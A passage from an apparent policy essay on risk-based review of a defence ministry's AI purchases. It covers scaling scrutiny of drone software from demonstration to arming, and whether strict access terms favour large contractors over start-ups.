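The ministry's time is also limited, so scrutiny should depend on risk. Suppose four reviewers have a total of 6,000 working hours a year and the ministry makes 300 AI purchases. If they treat every purchase alike, each gets 20 hours, which is too much for payroll software and far too little for a weapon. If they instead spend 4 hours on each of 270 low-risk purchases, 60 on each of 25 with a potential weapons use, and 600 on each of 5 weapons, they need 5,580 hours. The House defence bill that Field describes would similarly have the Pentagon adopt a risk-based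 approach to monitoring contractors' business systems.

For a single product, scrutiny can increase as the product gets closer to a weapon. The drone software might pass through these stages.

| Stage | What the start-up provides | Ministry's review time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Results on video that the ministry supplies | 4 hours |
| Service on camera drones | The standard evidence package, with a right for inspectors to verify it | 60 hours |
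| Decision to arm the drone | All design records, interviews with engineers and support for secret tests | 600 hours |

The start-up has to agree to every stage when it signs the first contract and keep full records from then on, because the third stage depends on what engineers wrote down during the first two.

Even with published rules, a programme office under pressure will be tempted to describe a targeting aid as an analyst's tool so that it stays in the second stage. Random checks of how offices classify their purchases would discourage this and take reviewers little time.

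### Whether heavy terms favour large companies

Much of the cost of complying with an access clause is the same whatever the size of the contract. A $40,000 cost would take up 20 per cent of a $200,000 pilot but 0.4 per cent of a $10 million programme. A large defence contractor already has lawyers and compliance staff, while a start-up would have to take engineers away from the product. One of Bowne's interviewees thought that companies that had cleared the Pentagon's barriers wanted to protect those barriers because they kept commercial rivals out. Traditional contractors in the survey slightly preferred FAR contracts, the kind with the most standard rules.

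Evidence requirements can nevertheless help an unknown company. Pentagon evaluators often give a lot of weight to past performance, which a new firm can't match. One interviewee's firm was new to defence and beat a major contractor after the agency gave competitors a synthetic dataset and judged them on the results. The interviewee believed the firm would never have won with a written proposal. A start-up with good test records would benefit similarly if the buyer read them. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) reports that experts see the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition as part of a broader change in how it buys technology and develops start-ups. Such opportunities may therefore become more common.

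Bargaining power matters as well as cost. A developer of frontier models can refuse terms it dislikes because it has few competitors, while a start-up with many competitors may accept whatever the ministry writes. If officials negotiate access separately with each company, the smallest firms could get the strictest terms, even when larger firms supply more dangerous systems. To avoid this, the ministry could set the same minimum access terms for every supplier at a given stage and pay small firms for the work of meeting them.
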